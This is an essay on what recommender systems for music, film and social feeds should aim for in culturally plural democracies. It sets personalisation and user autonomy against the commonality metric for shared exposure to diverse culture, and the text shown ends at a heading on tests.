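# What recommender systems should aim for in culturally plural democracies

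## How recommender systems choose, and why cultural pluralism raises a question about their goals

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders pick the next song on Spotify, the rows of films on Netflix and most of the posts in a social media feed. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The term also covers the people who assemble the catalogue, the labels on each item and the screen that shows the results. In an essay on music recommenders for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Georgina Born and colleagues argue that these other parts often explain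 a system's behaviour better than its algorithm does.

Most recommenders personalise, choosing items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. The predicted response is usually engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, plays, shares and time spent. Whether engagement is the right target is a question for any society, but it takes a particular form in a culturally plural democracy, partly because of how recommenders work.

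### From catalogue to feed

For about a decade, large platforms have built their recommenders as a series of stages that narrow a huge catalogue to a short list, according to *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent. The social network X has published the code of its "For You" feed, so anyone can inspect its stages.

When someone opens the feed, the software described by X (2026) first fetches that person's history of likes, replies and shares. It then gathers candidates from two places. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows; the rest come from a search across the whole network for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A prediction model then estimates, for each surviving post, the probability of fifteen different actions, among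 them liking, replying, sharing, muting the author and reporting the post. The software combines these estimates into a single score, a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \times P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who already appear in the list and adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network. After a final check for spam and violent material, the highest-scoring posts make up the feed.

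The weights can change which post ranks higher. In an invented example, post 1 has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, while post 2 has a 25 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply 5, post 2 wins by 0.275 to 0.20. If a reply counts 30 instead, post 1 wins by 0.70 to 0.40. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the company has decided that conversation is worth more.

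Narayanan explains that companies optimize for engagement for a practical reason, which is that it produces feedback on every item shown. A company may want satisfied users, revenue or even some civic benefit, but it has no good way to connect these goals to the choice of a single post at a given moment.

Candidate selection typically leaves a few hundred items, which limits what the later stages can recommend. Many platforms then reorder the ranked list to make it more varied, but *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that this achieves nothing if the candidates are all alike. For example, a later rule favouring songs in a minority language cannot promote a song that never became a candidate.

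Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and Tencent have both begun to replace several stages of this chain with a single model that generates the recommendations directly. Developers still have to choose the model's goal. *TGR* reports gains mostly in clicks, watch time, reading time and advertising revenue, although one of its models also includes diversity in its training objectives.

### How a small group gets worse recommendations

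The predictions are based largely on other people's behaviour. Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the records of users with similar histories. Its first commercial form was "customers who bought this also bought that". A later form, matrix factorisation, starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating or play count in some of the cells. The software finds a limited number of hidden attributes that together roughly reproduce the known values, then uses them to estimate the missing ones. This method requires no information about genre, language or ethnicity.

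A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a music service has 100 listeners and two tracks. Ninety listeners belong to a cultural majority. They rate track A, a mainstream hit, 5 out of 5 and have no interest in track B, a song in a minority language. The other ten rate B at 5 and A at 1. The service summarises everyone's taste with the single hidden attribute that best fits these ratings.

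| Listeners | Real rating of A | Real rating of B | Predicted rating of A | Predicted rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in the majority | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 in the minority | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.03 |

The service plays track A to everybody, although nobody wrote a rule against the minority. Ninety ratings of 5 dominate the fit, so the best single attribute is in effect how much a person likes A, and the model treats the minority's strong liking for B as noise. A second attribute would make the predictions exact. Real systems use hundreds of attributes or more, but real catalogues also involve far more tastes than this example, and a system that limits the number of attributes first loses the patterns that account for the least of the data.

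Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of this. When a minority likes entirely different items from the majority and carries less weight in the table, the software discards the minority's preferences and recommends popular items instead, across a range of limits on its learning. Missing data can have the same effect. In one of their examples, leaving 2 of 100 cells unobserved is enough. They also trained a recommender built on a language model, using reading records from the book site Goodreads. It too mostly offered popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones, so the problem is not limited to matrix factorisation.

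Recommender systems show popular items even more often than their popularity warrants, a tendency called popularity bias. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) studied its effect on users and found that those with little interest in popular items always received the least accurate recommendations.

The bias can reinforce itself over time, because badly served users leave and stop supplying data. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models two groups of users who visit more often when the recommendations suit them and less often when they do not. When the software has trouble telling the groups apart, the smaller group gradually leaves once the larger group's share of users passes a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was only 35 per cent, and one group disappeared even though the two were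 equal in size. Logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform are consistent with the model. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche items stopped using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. That comparison cannot show that poor recommendations caused them to leave, since people with unusual tastes may be more likely to leave for other reasons.

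None of this research measured culture directly. A member of the majority may love obscure jazz, and a large minority may have its own stars. But the bias arises when a group is small and its tastes differ from the mainstream, and this is true of many cultural minorities. Designers can reduce the bias. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) gave extra weight in training to very active users with niche tastes, and recommendations improved both overall and for niche users.

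Standard tests can easily miss the problem. A common measure of accuracy, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives credit for each relevant item in a user's list, with more credit near the top. This total is divided by the score of a perfect list, and the results are averaged over all users. If the test looks only at the first track and gives credit in proportion to the rating, each majority listener in the example scores 1 and each minority listener 0.2. The service scores 0.92 overall, which looks excellent. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) object to the habit of reporting only averages, because two systems with the same mean can treat their users very differently. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) found a difference of 32 per cent in NDCG between advantaged and disadvantaged users of one model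 on grocery data.

### Goals, metrics, constraints and outcomes

Arguments about recommenders often confuse goals, metrics, constraints and outcomes. A goal is what the system ought to achieve. A metric is a number that stands in for the goal. A constraint limits what the system may do while it pursues some other target. An outcome is what then happens among people.

Facebook's 2018 redesign shows how far a recommender system's results can diverge from its stated goal. The company said it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Its metric, "meaningful social interactions", was a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and similar responses. According to Narayanan, the redesign had the opposite of its intended effect, and posts that provoked outrage and division gained reach. YouTube similarly had trouble with a cruder metric. Until 2012 it ranked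 videos by the likelihood of a click, and uploaders responded with misleading thumbnails.

*User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* gives an example of a constraint. Its method keeps accuracy as the target but caps the gap in recommendation quality between two groups of users. In the experiments, the cap was half the original gap. Such a cap would help the ten listeners in the example, but it would do nothing to introduce them and the other ninety to each other, which is a different goal.

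Outsiders can rarely tell what a recommender system's goal is from its design. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares platforms' practice with a benchmark of independent advice and lists fifteen other objectives that might explain a departure from it, including retention, advertising, ideological influence and public welfare. For example, a service that promotes songs in a national language might be following a cultural policy or might have found that such songs keep subscribers.

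### Diversity of source, content and exposure

Most proposals for a better recommender use the word "diversity", which has several meanings. Source diversity concerns who makes and owns the material, including how many publishers, labels or studios there are and which parts of society they come from. Content diversity is the variety of genres, languages, topics or viewpoints among the items. Exposure diversity is the variety that people actually see or hear, which may be much narrower than what the catalogue contains, as when a service offers music in eighty languages but plays each listener songs in only one.

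Whether personalisation increases diversity can also depend on whether one cares about the range of content each person consumes or the range across all users. When Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations, the podcasts each person streamed became 11.5 per cent less diverse, while those streamed by all users together became almost 6 per cent more diverse, according to experiments that Bengani and colleagues summarise. Each person listened to a narrower range, but people's choices differed more from one another's.

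Agreement on a definition of diversity looks unlikely. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve practitioners at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, all with a public mission, and found that their ideas of diversity varied greatly. They also cite an older distinction in media theory between reflection, which gives groups and ideas space in proportion to their place in society, and openness, which gives them equal space. In a population split 90 to 10, reflection would give the smaller group a tenth of the places and openness would give it half, and there is no way to decide between these shares from the data.

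### What cultural pluralism adds

A culturally plural democracy is a state whose citizens have equal political rights but belong to several lasting groups that differ in language, religion, ethnicity or artistic tradition. Political theorists disagree about how such a state should treat culture. Supporters of liberal neutrality argue that it should guarantee everyone the same rights and favour no group's way of life, leaving culture to private choice. Multiculturalists argue that equal rights are not enough, and that public institutions should recognise minority cultures and help them to continue. Interculturalists emphasise dialogue and contact between groups. Their position arose partly from the complaint that multicultural policies had let communities live apart.

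A personalised recommender can produce results that differ by cultural group even though it looks neutral in the liberal sense, because it takes users one at a time and contains no rule about culture. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match its thumbnails to their race. Black users saw a film advertised with a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask about race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, since viewing histories alone can be enough to infer something close to race. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Born and colleagues quote, made a similar complaint about politics, saying oppressed groups had found that appeals to treat everyone simply as a unique individual left the real consequences of group difference in place.

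A defender of neutrality can reasonably reply that popularity bias is a failure by personalisation's own standard, because the ten listeners did not get what they wanted. On this view, better predictions would fix the problem without a theory of culture.

If the predictions were perfect, the ninety would hear track A, the ten would hear track B, every user would be content, and NDCG would be 1. The two groups would also never hear each other's songs, even though they live in the same democracy and use the same music service. Some people see nothing wrong with that. Others think that a democracy needs some common culture, that full membership of a society includes a place in its cultural life (cultural citizenship), or that a minority needs its music to reach the next generation as well as its present fans. Better prediction cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what the system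 should aim for.

Most discussion of what recommender systems should aim for has concerned news, and its standards transfer badly to music and film. A news story can be false, it goes stale within days, and citizens may need it to vote, so it makes sense to ask whether a feed is accurate and covers the main positions in a dispute. A song has no opposing side to cover, and people play it repeatedly, for nostalgia, for concentration or to discover something new. Their taste also changes with what they hear. Born and colleagues add that music, films and books create their own publics, groups of people who know they share an experience, and can lead audiences to identify with people unlike themselves. A listener who never encounters a neighbour's music is not misinformed as a result, so a case for changing what she hears has to rest on something other than her need for information.

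## The view that recommenders should serve each person's own preferences

One view is that nobody should change what a listener hears unless she asks. On this view, a recommender works for the person using it, much as a good bookseller does, and it succeeds when she gets what she wants. Companies personalise because it is profitable, but the moral position does not depend on that, and by its standard much of what they do is wrong. Franck and Peitz list sponsored recommendations and promotion of the platform's own offers among the commercial objectives. A service that pursues these when they conflict with what a listener wants has failed her, even if its recommendations draw on detailed knowledge of her habits.

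### Why a person's own preferences might come first

The argument starts from autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, note that media choices influence how people think and who they want to be. Someone who overrides those choices for the user's own good is acting paternalistically and needs a reason for claiming to know better. Curators also have their own tastes and loyalties, and it is the listener who bears the consequences of their mistakes. The British House of Lords took a similar position in 2013. It accepted that media policy should take account of what people consume, but concluded that measures to promote diversity should be limited to what is on offer.

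Cultural pluralism strengthens the argument, because people leave cultures and mix them. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines Farah, a Muslim woman from a conservative family who now thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed fills with conservative religious content, possibly just because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. She concludes that she must still be behaving like a conservative, and pulls away from her relatives. Farah's feed resulted from a crude guess, but a recommender designed to keep people in touch with "their" community could show her the same content by design.

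Personalisation can also help people leave behind an identity that others have assumed for them. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The services made these suggestions without an editor having to decide that she belonged to a group.

Accurate personalisation also serves minority tastes better than a shared channel does. If the 90 majority and 10 minority listeners from the earlier example share a single radio channel that plays only the mainstream hit, the minority listeners hear music they rate 1 out of 5. Giving the minority-language song a tenth of the airtime, in proportion to their numbers, raises their average rating to 1.4 but lowers the majority's from 5 to 4.5, because majority listeners rate that song 0. Accurate personalisation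 gives everyone music they rate 5, although popularity bias keeps real services well short of that.

### Clicks, stated wishes and considered preferences

All this assumes the service knows what people prefer, and "prefer" can mean several things. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour, such as clicks, plays and skips. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. In a paper on language models and online public debate, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. The autonomy argument supports serving considered preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

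Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger every time. What people say about their music preferences may be unreliable too, since they like to be thought to have good taste.

But behaviour is ambiguous too. In one of Brown's examples, someone scrolling through a feed stops at a video for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because she hated it, or looked away to talk to her spouse. The system records the same twelve seconds regardless. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people simply have and those they endorse on reflection, and cites an experiment on phone use in which the two differed. When researchers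 offered people limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override, 78 per cent set them and kept using them to the end of the study. The experiment cut use by 22 minutes a day.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company that cared only about its users' happiness could still misjudge what they want. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

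Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability $q$; once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability $p$, however, the impulsive side moves on to the next item before the reflective side can decide. If a wanted item is worth $v$ on average and the time each item takes is worth $W$, the expected net benefit of a session is

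$$\frac{v}{1-q} - W\left(\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The bracket is the length of the session, wanted items plus unwanted ones. Suppose $q$ is 0.9, $v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1. If $p$ is 0.5, the average session lasts 11 items and leaves the user better off by 4. If the company then finds more compulsive content, raising $p$ to 0.9, the average session grows to 19 items and leaves her worse off by 4. If she can foresee this, she will stop opening the app, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly quit. If the company had raised $q$ instead, sessions would also have grown, but she would have been better off. The company cannot tell from session length alone whether it has raised $p$ or $q$.

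### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between revealed and stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each person, while hiding them from view. As a baseline for what each person would have seen based only on whom they followed, the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from those accounts. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

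Overall, participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They rated the algorithm's political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. After reading them, participants felt worse about those opponents.

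The researchers then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger, hostility and partisanship. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. The fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed became no more one-sided, though that rule adds a social goal to the user's wishes.

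The pattern may be reversed for cultural groups. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own ethnic group by reflex but their own party deliberately. If so, ranking by stated preference would show them more from other ethnic groups and less from other parties. Two studies are limited evidence for this, and Milli and colleagues could rerank only about twenty tweets per person. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

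Later work on X suggests that deliberate choices do track what people care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified among those posts had a slight negative correlation with their own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans. Replies may be part of the reason, because they fitted people's values much less well than likes and reposts did, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who keeps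 arguing with posts she detests may therefore see more of them, although Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally.

### Giving users the controls

On this view, if clicks are a poor guide to what people want, recommenders should let people say what they want and adjust accordingly. "Show less" buttons and short surveys already do a little of this. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, which let people on the social network Bluesky build their own feeds from topics, keywords and authors. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) explores controls that let users choose more variety by loosening personalisation or adding randomness.

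A more ambitious proposal, known as middleware, would let outside organisations rank a platform's content and let each user choose among them. A listener could have a minority-language radio station rank her music feed for a month and then switch back. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) similarly proposes letting users choose among audited ranking algorithms and compare their feeds side by side. Lazar and colleagues would go further and replace current recommenders with ones built on language models. Users would give instructions in ordinary words, and could read and correct the system's written record of their preferences.

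Earlier research reviewed in *PILOT* (2025) found that user controls can improve satisfaction and people's sense of agency. It also found that people given the same recommender adjusted it in very different ways, which makes it harder to justify one setting for everybody.

However, Lazar and colleagues report that only a small minority of people use the controls, and that middleware has largely stalled because platforms will not share their behavioural data. Brown replies that the evidence of low use concerns today's limited buttons and may not apply to a recommender that people can talk to. Lazar and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer to the burden on users.

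People who leave the controls alone can still influence their recommendations by changing what they click, but this is hard. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a listener who wants calm music while she works, on a service that values long listening. Suppose calm music keeps her listening for four tracks and livelier music for ten. For the service to get more listening from recommending calm music, she has to accept the lively recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, even though she finds them hard to switch off. Her task is even harder when people with other tastes have shaped the service's default, because she must first distinguish herself from them. Members of a cultural minority will often be in that position.

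Brown acknowledges that full control also has a drawback. If Spotify had played only what Ellie House asked for, she would probably never have heard the playlist that set her thinking. Brown suggests that designers keep the system's guesses, but tell the user what pattern they are based on and ask whether she wants more.

### Where preferences come from

House could not have asked for something she did not yet know she wanted. Born and colleagues make a similar but more general objection to personalised music. Taste develops over years, partly through what people happen to hear, and recommenders now supply much of that, so a service helps to form the preferences by which it later measures its success. Yet designers, they argue, treat listeners as people who arrive with finished tastes and need help only in finding the next similar track.

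Judging recommenders by how well they satisfy preferences is circular, because recommenders also shape those preferences. Imagine two services with similar teenage listeners. One plays them mainstream hits until they love mainstream hits. The other also plays them songs in their grandparents' language, and some of them come to love those. After five years both services have satisfied customers and excellent accuracy scores, so we cannot tell which did better by testing only whether preferences are satisfied. Born and colleagues add that a system trained on logs can only follow paths that earlier listeners have taken, whereas part of the pleasure of music is having one's expectations exceeded. They conclude that curators must judge what will help a listener's taste grow.

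Inequality makes this objection stronger. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites the argument by feminist and critical race scholars that people's preferences about work, care or obedience can reflect their place in a hierarchy more than free choice. Something similar could be true of cultural preferences. A child who has learned at school to be embarrassed by her family's language may skip every song in it, and a personalised service will then stop playing them.

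Using considered preferences instead of clicks helps only in part. The definition requires a richer set of options, so a service that followed it would have to let the child hear the songs in a setting where nobody mocks them. But somebody must decide which options make the set rich enough and how many hearings count as a fair trial. Her preferences cannot settle those questions, because the trial is supposed to form them.

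Defenders of personalisation can fairly reply that every alternative also shapes tastes, whether it is a public broadcaster's playlist, a school music lesson or a rule that a fifth of all songs must come from minority cultures. If influence on taste disqualifies a standard, it disqualifies all of these. The alternatives also need someone with the authority to decide which tastes are worth forming. Born and colleagues would give that role to human editors who answer to communities of knowledgeable listeners, but a listener may not belong to such a community, or may have left one. Personalisation at least leaves the final decision to the listener, who has to live with the result.

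Some defenders might add that users are less malleable than the objection implies. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting, and cites surveys in which users report doing this. In the model, however, people return to "innate" preferences, and Born and colleagues dispute that such preferences exist. Ignoring recommendations also does little to protect a child whose tastes are still forming.

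The objection therefore refutes the claim that present preferences are the only standard, but it does not establish another standard to replace them. The reply shows that personalisation still has an advantage, provided that users can notice how a service is influencing them and undo that influence.

### Whether a nudge toward diversity respects autonomy

A nudge presents options in a way that makes one choice more likely without removing the others. Whether nudging people toward diverse content violates their autonomy depends first on what autonomy means. If it means negative liberty, or freedom from interference, then adding unrequested items to someone's recommendations infringes it, even if she likes variety. Helberger and colleagues also consider positive liberty, the ability to direct one's own life. This ability requires good options to choose from, so a recommender can increase it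 by showing people such options.

They then use a scheme from the behavioural researchers Hansen and Jespersen to sort nudges by whether people can see them and whether they prompt reflection or work on habit. The musical examples here are invented.

| | The listener can see it | The listener cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reflection | A yearly summary shows which languages she has listened to | A label says "chosen for your taste" on a song that an editor added to meet a quota |
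| Works on habit | A playlist of minority-language music, marked as an editorial choice, comes first by default | Minority-language songs move up her ranking without notice |

Helberger and colleagues are least troubled by the yearly summary, which leaves the listener to draw her own conclusions. They find the open default more problematic, because people tend to take whatever comes first, but acceptable with safeguards. The listener should be able to reset it, choose a different recommendation logic or complain, and the service might occasionally prompt her to review her settings. Helberger and colleagues reject hidden manipulation of choices even for a noble purpose, partly because it leaves people responsible for decisions they would not otherwise have made.

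Much engagement ranking would do badly on the same test, because it relies on habit and few users can tell why an item has appeared. A supporter of autonomy therefore has no reason to treat the current arrangement as an unobjectionable baseline for judging a diverse default.

The safeguards are weaker than they look, though. If hardly anyone uses the controls, hardly anyone will change a default, and an optional playlist will shape the listening of millions who never thought about it. The same is true of a default that repeats people's past clicks. A service needs some default for every new user, so respect for autonomy is a reason to make any default visible and easy to change, but not to prefer one based on past behaviour.

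## The view that recommenders should create shared experience of diverse culture

Some of what a listener wants depends on what other people hear. For example, a woman from a minority might like her neighbours to know some of her music, but she can't bring that about by changing the settings in her own account.

Georgina Born, an anthropologist of music at University College London, and her collaborators Fernando Diaz, Andres Ferraro and Gustavo Ferreira want recommenders for music, films and books to do more than personalise. They want them also to familiarise a whole population with a diverse range of culture, so that people have this experience in common. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira et al., 2023) makes the case for this goal and presents a metric for it, called commonality.

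The argument for this view starts from the scale of recommendation. Born, Morris and colleagues (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture* that billions of suggestions, repeated over years and across whole regions, shape what people know about culture as well as what they like. This is plausible, but Ferraro and colleagues call it a founding assumption and acknowledge that recommender researchers have not yet identified or studied these cumulative effects.

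### Public service media and the meanings of universality

If recommenders shape a society's culture, someone has to say what they should shape it towards. Ferraro and colleagues look for guidance to public service media, such as the BBC and its Canadian and Australian counterparts. These are broadcasters and platforms that have a public remit, are accountable to the public and are in principle independent of government. They have spent decades deciding what to offer an entire population, and large recommenders now do much the same. In *Recommenders with Values*, the BBC's recommender team calls its recommendations "editorial choices at scale".

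From the principles of public service media Ferraro and colleagues select universality, diversity and citizenship, which they think commercial platforms could adopt too. Universality is the least familiar of these outside broadcasting, and people use the word in different ways. Martin (2023), in *Universality*, divides it into universal access and universal appeal. Born distinguishes three meanings:

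- Universality of access means that everyone can receive the service, wherever they live and without paying at the point of use.
- Universality of genre means that the service offers the full range of content, from news to entertainment.
- Social and cultural universality means that the service meets the needs of minorities as well as the majority, and also creates experiences that the whole society shares.

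A music service with a free tier and a very large catalogue partly achieves universality of access and genre. Social and cultural universality is harder to achieve because it depends on which listeners hear which music.

On British television, shared experience increasingly depends on software. The Future of TV Distribution Stakeholder Forum's *Stakeholder Forum Papers* (2026) cite a forecast that the share of homes receiving television only over the internet will rise from 18 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2040, although the forum doubts some of the assumptions behind it. Regulators could require broadcasters to show the news in prime time and could give public channels a prominent place in the programme guide. On-demand menus tend to make news, current affairs and serious factual programmes less visible, so a broadcaster can lose its shared audience even if its signal still reaches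 everyone.

The forum also distinguishes the interests of consumers, which concern individual benefit, from those of citizens, which concern benefit to society. It compares public service broadcasting to schools, which help even people who never attended them, because they create an educated society. On this argument, a listener's own preferences are not the only thing that should count, because what she knows also affects other people. A defender of personalisation can answer that her neighbours' wish to be better understood gives them no claim on her playlist. Ferraro and colleagues do not settle that dispute, but their proposal is milder than the objection suggests, since it adds songs to a list and she remains free to skip them.

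Some public broadcasters already build civic goals into their recommenders. At Swedish Radio, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025), journalists label each story by whether it serves the organisation's main public service goals. The Dutch broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses their answers to weight its recommendations. Both methods value stories or programmes individually, so neither measures common experience. A broadcaster could use either one to raise the average value of its recommendations while showing the best programmes to the same keen minority every time.

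### Cultural citizenship

Diversity and common experience do not always occur together. Suppose that songs in a minority language make up a tenth of all plays on each of two music services. On the first, a tenth of the listeners play only these songs and the rest never hear them. On the second, the songs make up a tenth of what each listener plays. Both services have the same overall variety, but only the second gives its listeners a shared experience of diverse music. A service that gave everyone the same ten mainstream hits would create a common experience with no diversity.

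Ferraro and colleagues unite the two principles under the idea of cultural citizenship. In 1950 the sociologist T. H. Marshall described citizenship as having grown in stages, from civil to political to social rights. Later theorists added a cultural stage in response to migration, globalisation and the claims of marginalised groups. This stage includes the right to a visible and dignified place in public culture, and to keep a distinct identity and pass it on.

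For a recommender, this implies both intercultural exposure, to the work of other groups, and intracultural exposure, to the work of one's own. Born adds that societies still need integration alongside mutual recognition, and that integration requires some common experience and identity. Separate channels for each community would therefore fall short, even if every channel were excellent, and so would a single national channel that ignored minorities. Born acknowledges that public broadcasters came close to the second model until the 1980s, because they assumed a fairly homogeneous national audience.

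Stuart Hall, a leading theorist of race and culture, argued in 1993 that the quality of life of black people and other ethnic minorities depends on how much the whole society knows about their experience. Ferraro and colleagues add that people grasp this experience most compellingly through black music, films and literature. If Hall is right, minorities can benefit from what a service recommends to the majority. A service that measures only whether users like their own recommendations will miss that benefit.

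The philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats emotion as a basic part of ethical reasoning. In her view, citizens develop compassion for people unlike themselves partly through art that engages their feelings, so they need access to art from many traditions. This is partly a claim about psychology, and the argument for shared listening is weaker if hearing recommended songs in the ordinary way does not foster that compassion.

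Having the experience together might also matter. Born's view that music and films create their own publics draws on the theorist Michael Warner, who holds that the members of a public must be aware of one another. *Recommender systems as cultural technologies* (Born, 2022) gives the example of Mexican cinema from the 1930s to the late 1950s. The media scholar Jesús Martín-Barbero argued that these films succeeded less because of their actors or their producers' business skill than because audiences found in them the collective experience of the Mexican Revolution. People in a cinema can also see who else has come, unlike someone listening to a personalised playlist on headphones.

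These arguments support somewhat different policies. Hall's argument requires the majority to learn about minorities, though little is lost if a few people never do. Warner's requires people to experience the same particular works and to know that they have them in common. The argument from the right to pass on an identity requires minority listeners to hear their own music, whether or not anyone else does. Ferraro and colleagues designed a single metric to serve all three aims.

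### How the metric works

Editors first choose the categories that a service should promote, such as films by women or music from West Africa. The metric then measures how familiar each user becomes with a category, and combines the results so that the score falls sharply if anyone is left out.

Take a category $g$ and the ranked list $\pi_u$ that a recommender gives to user $u$. If the user looks at the first $k$ items, her recall is the share of the whole category that she has met:

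$$R(\pi_u, k, g) = \frac{\text{items from } g \text{ among the first } k}{\text{all items in } g}$$

Nobody knows in advance how far down the list she will go, so Ferraro and colleagues use a simple model of browsing. After each item she continues with probability $\gamma$, called her patience, and otherwise stops. The probability that she stops at exactly item $k$ is

$$\Pr(k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

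With a patience of 0.8 she looks at five items on average, and with 0.9 at ten. Her familiarity with the category is the recall she can expect, averaged over all the places where she might stop:

$$F_{u,g} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Pr(k)\, R(\pi_u, k, g)$$

Suppose the category has two songs and her patience is 0.8. One song is second in her list and the other is too far down to matter. She has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the second song, and if she does, she has encountered half the category. Her familiarity is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If that song were fifth in the list, her familiarity would be about 0.2.

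Commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with the category. Ferraro and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the familiarity of all the users:

$$C_g = \prod_{u} F_{u,g}$$

Most measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness take an average instead, and the two methods can disagree about which service is better:

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
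| Service A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Service B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Service B has the higher average because the first listener's excellent exposure makes up for the second listener's neglect, but Service A has twice the commonality.

Multiplying many fractions gives a tiny number. If a thousand users each had a familiarity of 0.4, the commonality would be about $10^{-398}$, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Ferraro and colleagues therefore use logarithms, which do not change how the services rank. The geometric mean of the users' familiarity also preserves the ranking and is easier to read, at 0.40 for Service A and 0.28 for Service B.

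Because it uses recall, commonality also differs from most fairness metrics, which measure how much of the list a category occupies. A list of ten films that includes both films from a category of two covers the whole category, although they fill only a fifth of the list. Large categories are harder to cover. If a category has a thousand songs and the user's patience is 0.8, a list containing only those songs would give her a familiarity of 0.005.

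For this reason a service cannot sensibly average commonality across categories, because one small category may have a value many times larger than the rest and decide the result alone. Ferraro and colleagues instead use the Borda count, a method of counting ranked votes. For each category, the recommender with the highest commonality gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on, and the lowest total wins. Suppose one of two recommenders leads by a wide margin on Central African films but trails on films by women and on independent films. It gets 5 points and its rival gets 4, so it loses, though it might well have won if the values had been averaged.

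The Borda method ignores the size of each lead, so a recommender can win overall by narrowly leading in most categories, even if it does terribly in one. The totals are also only relative, so a company can use them to choose among recommenders but not to find out whether the winner has made people familiar with anything.

### Tests on films, music and books

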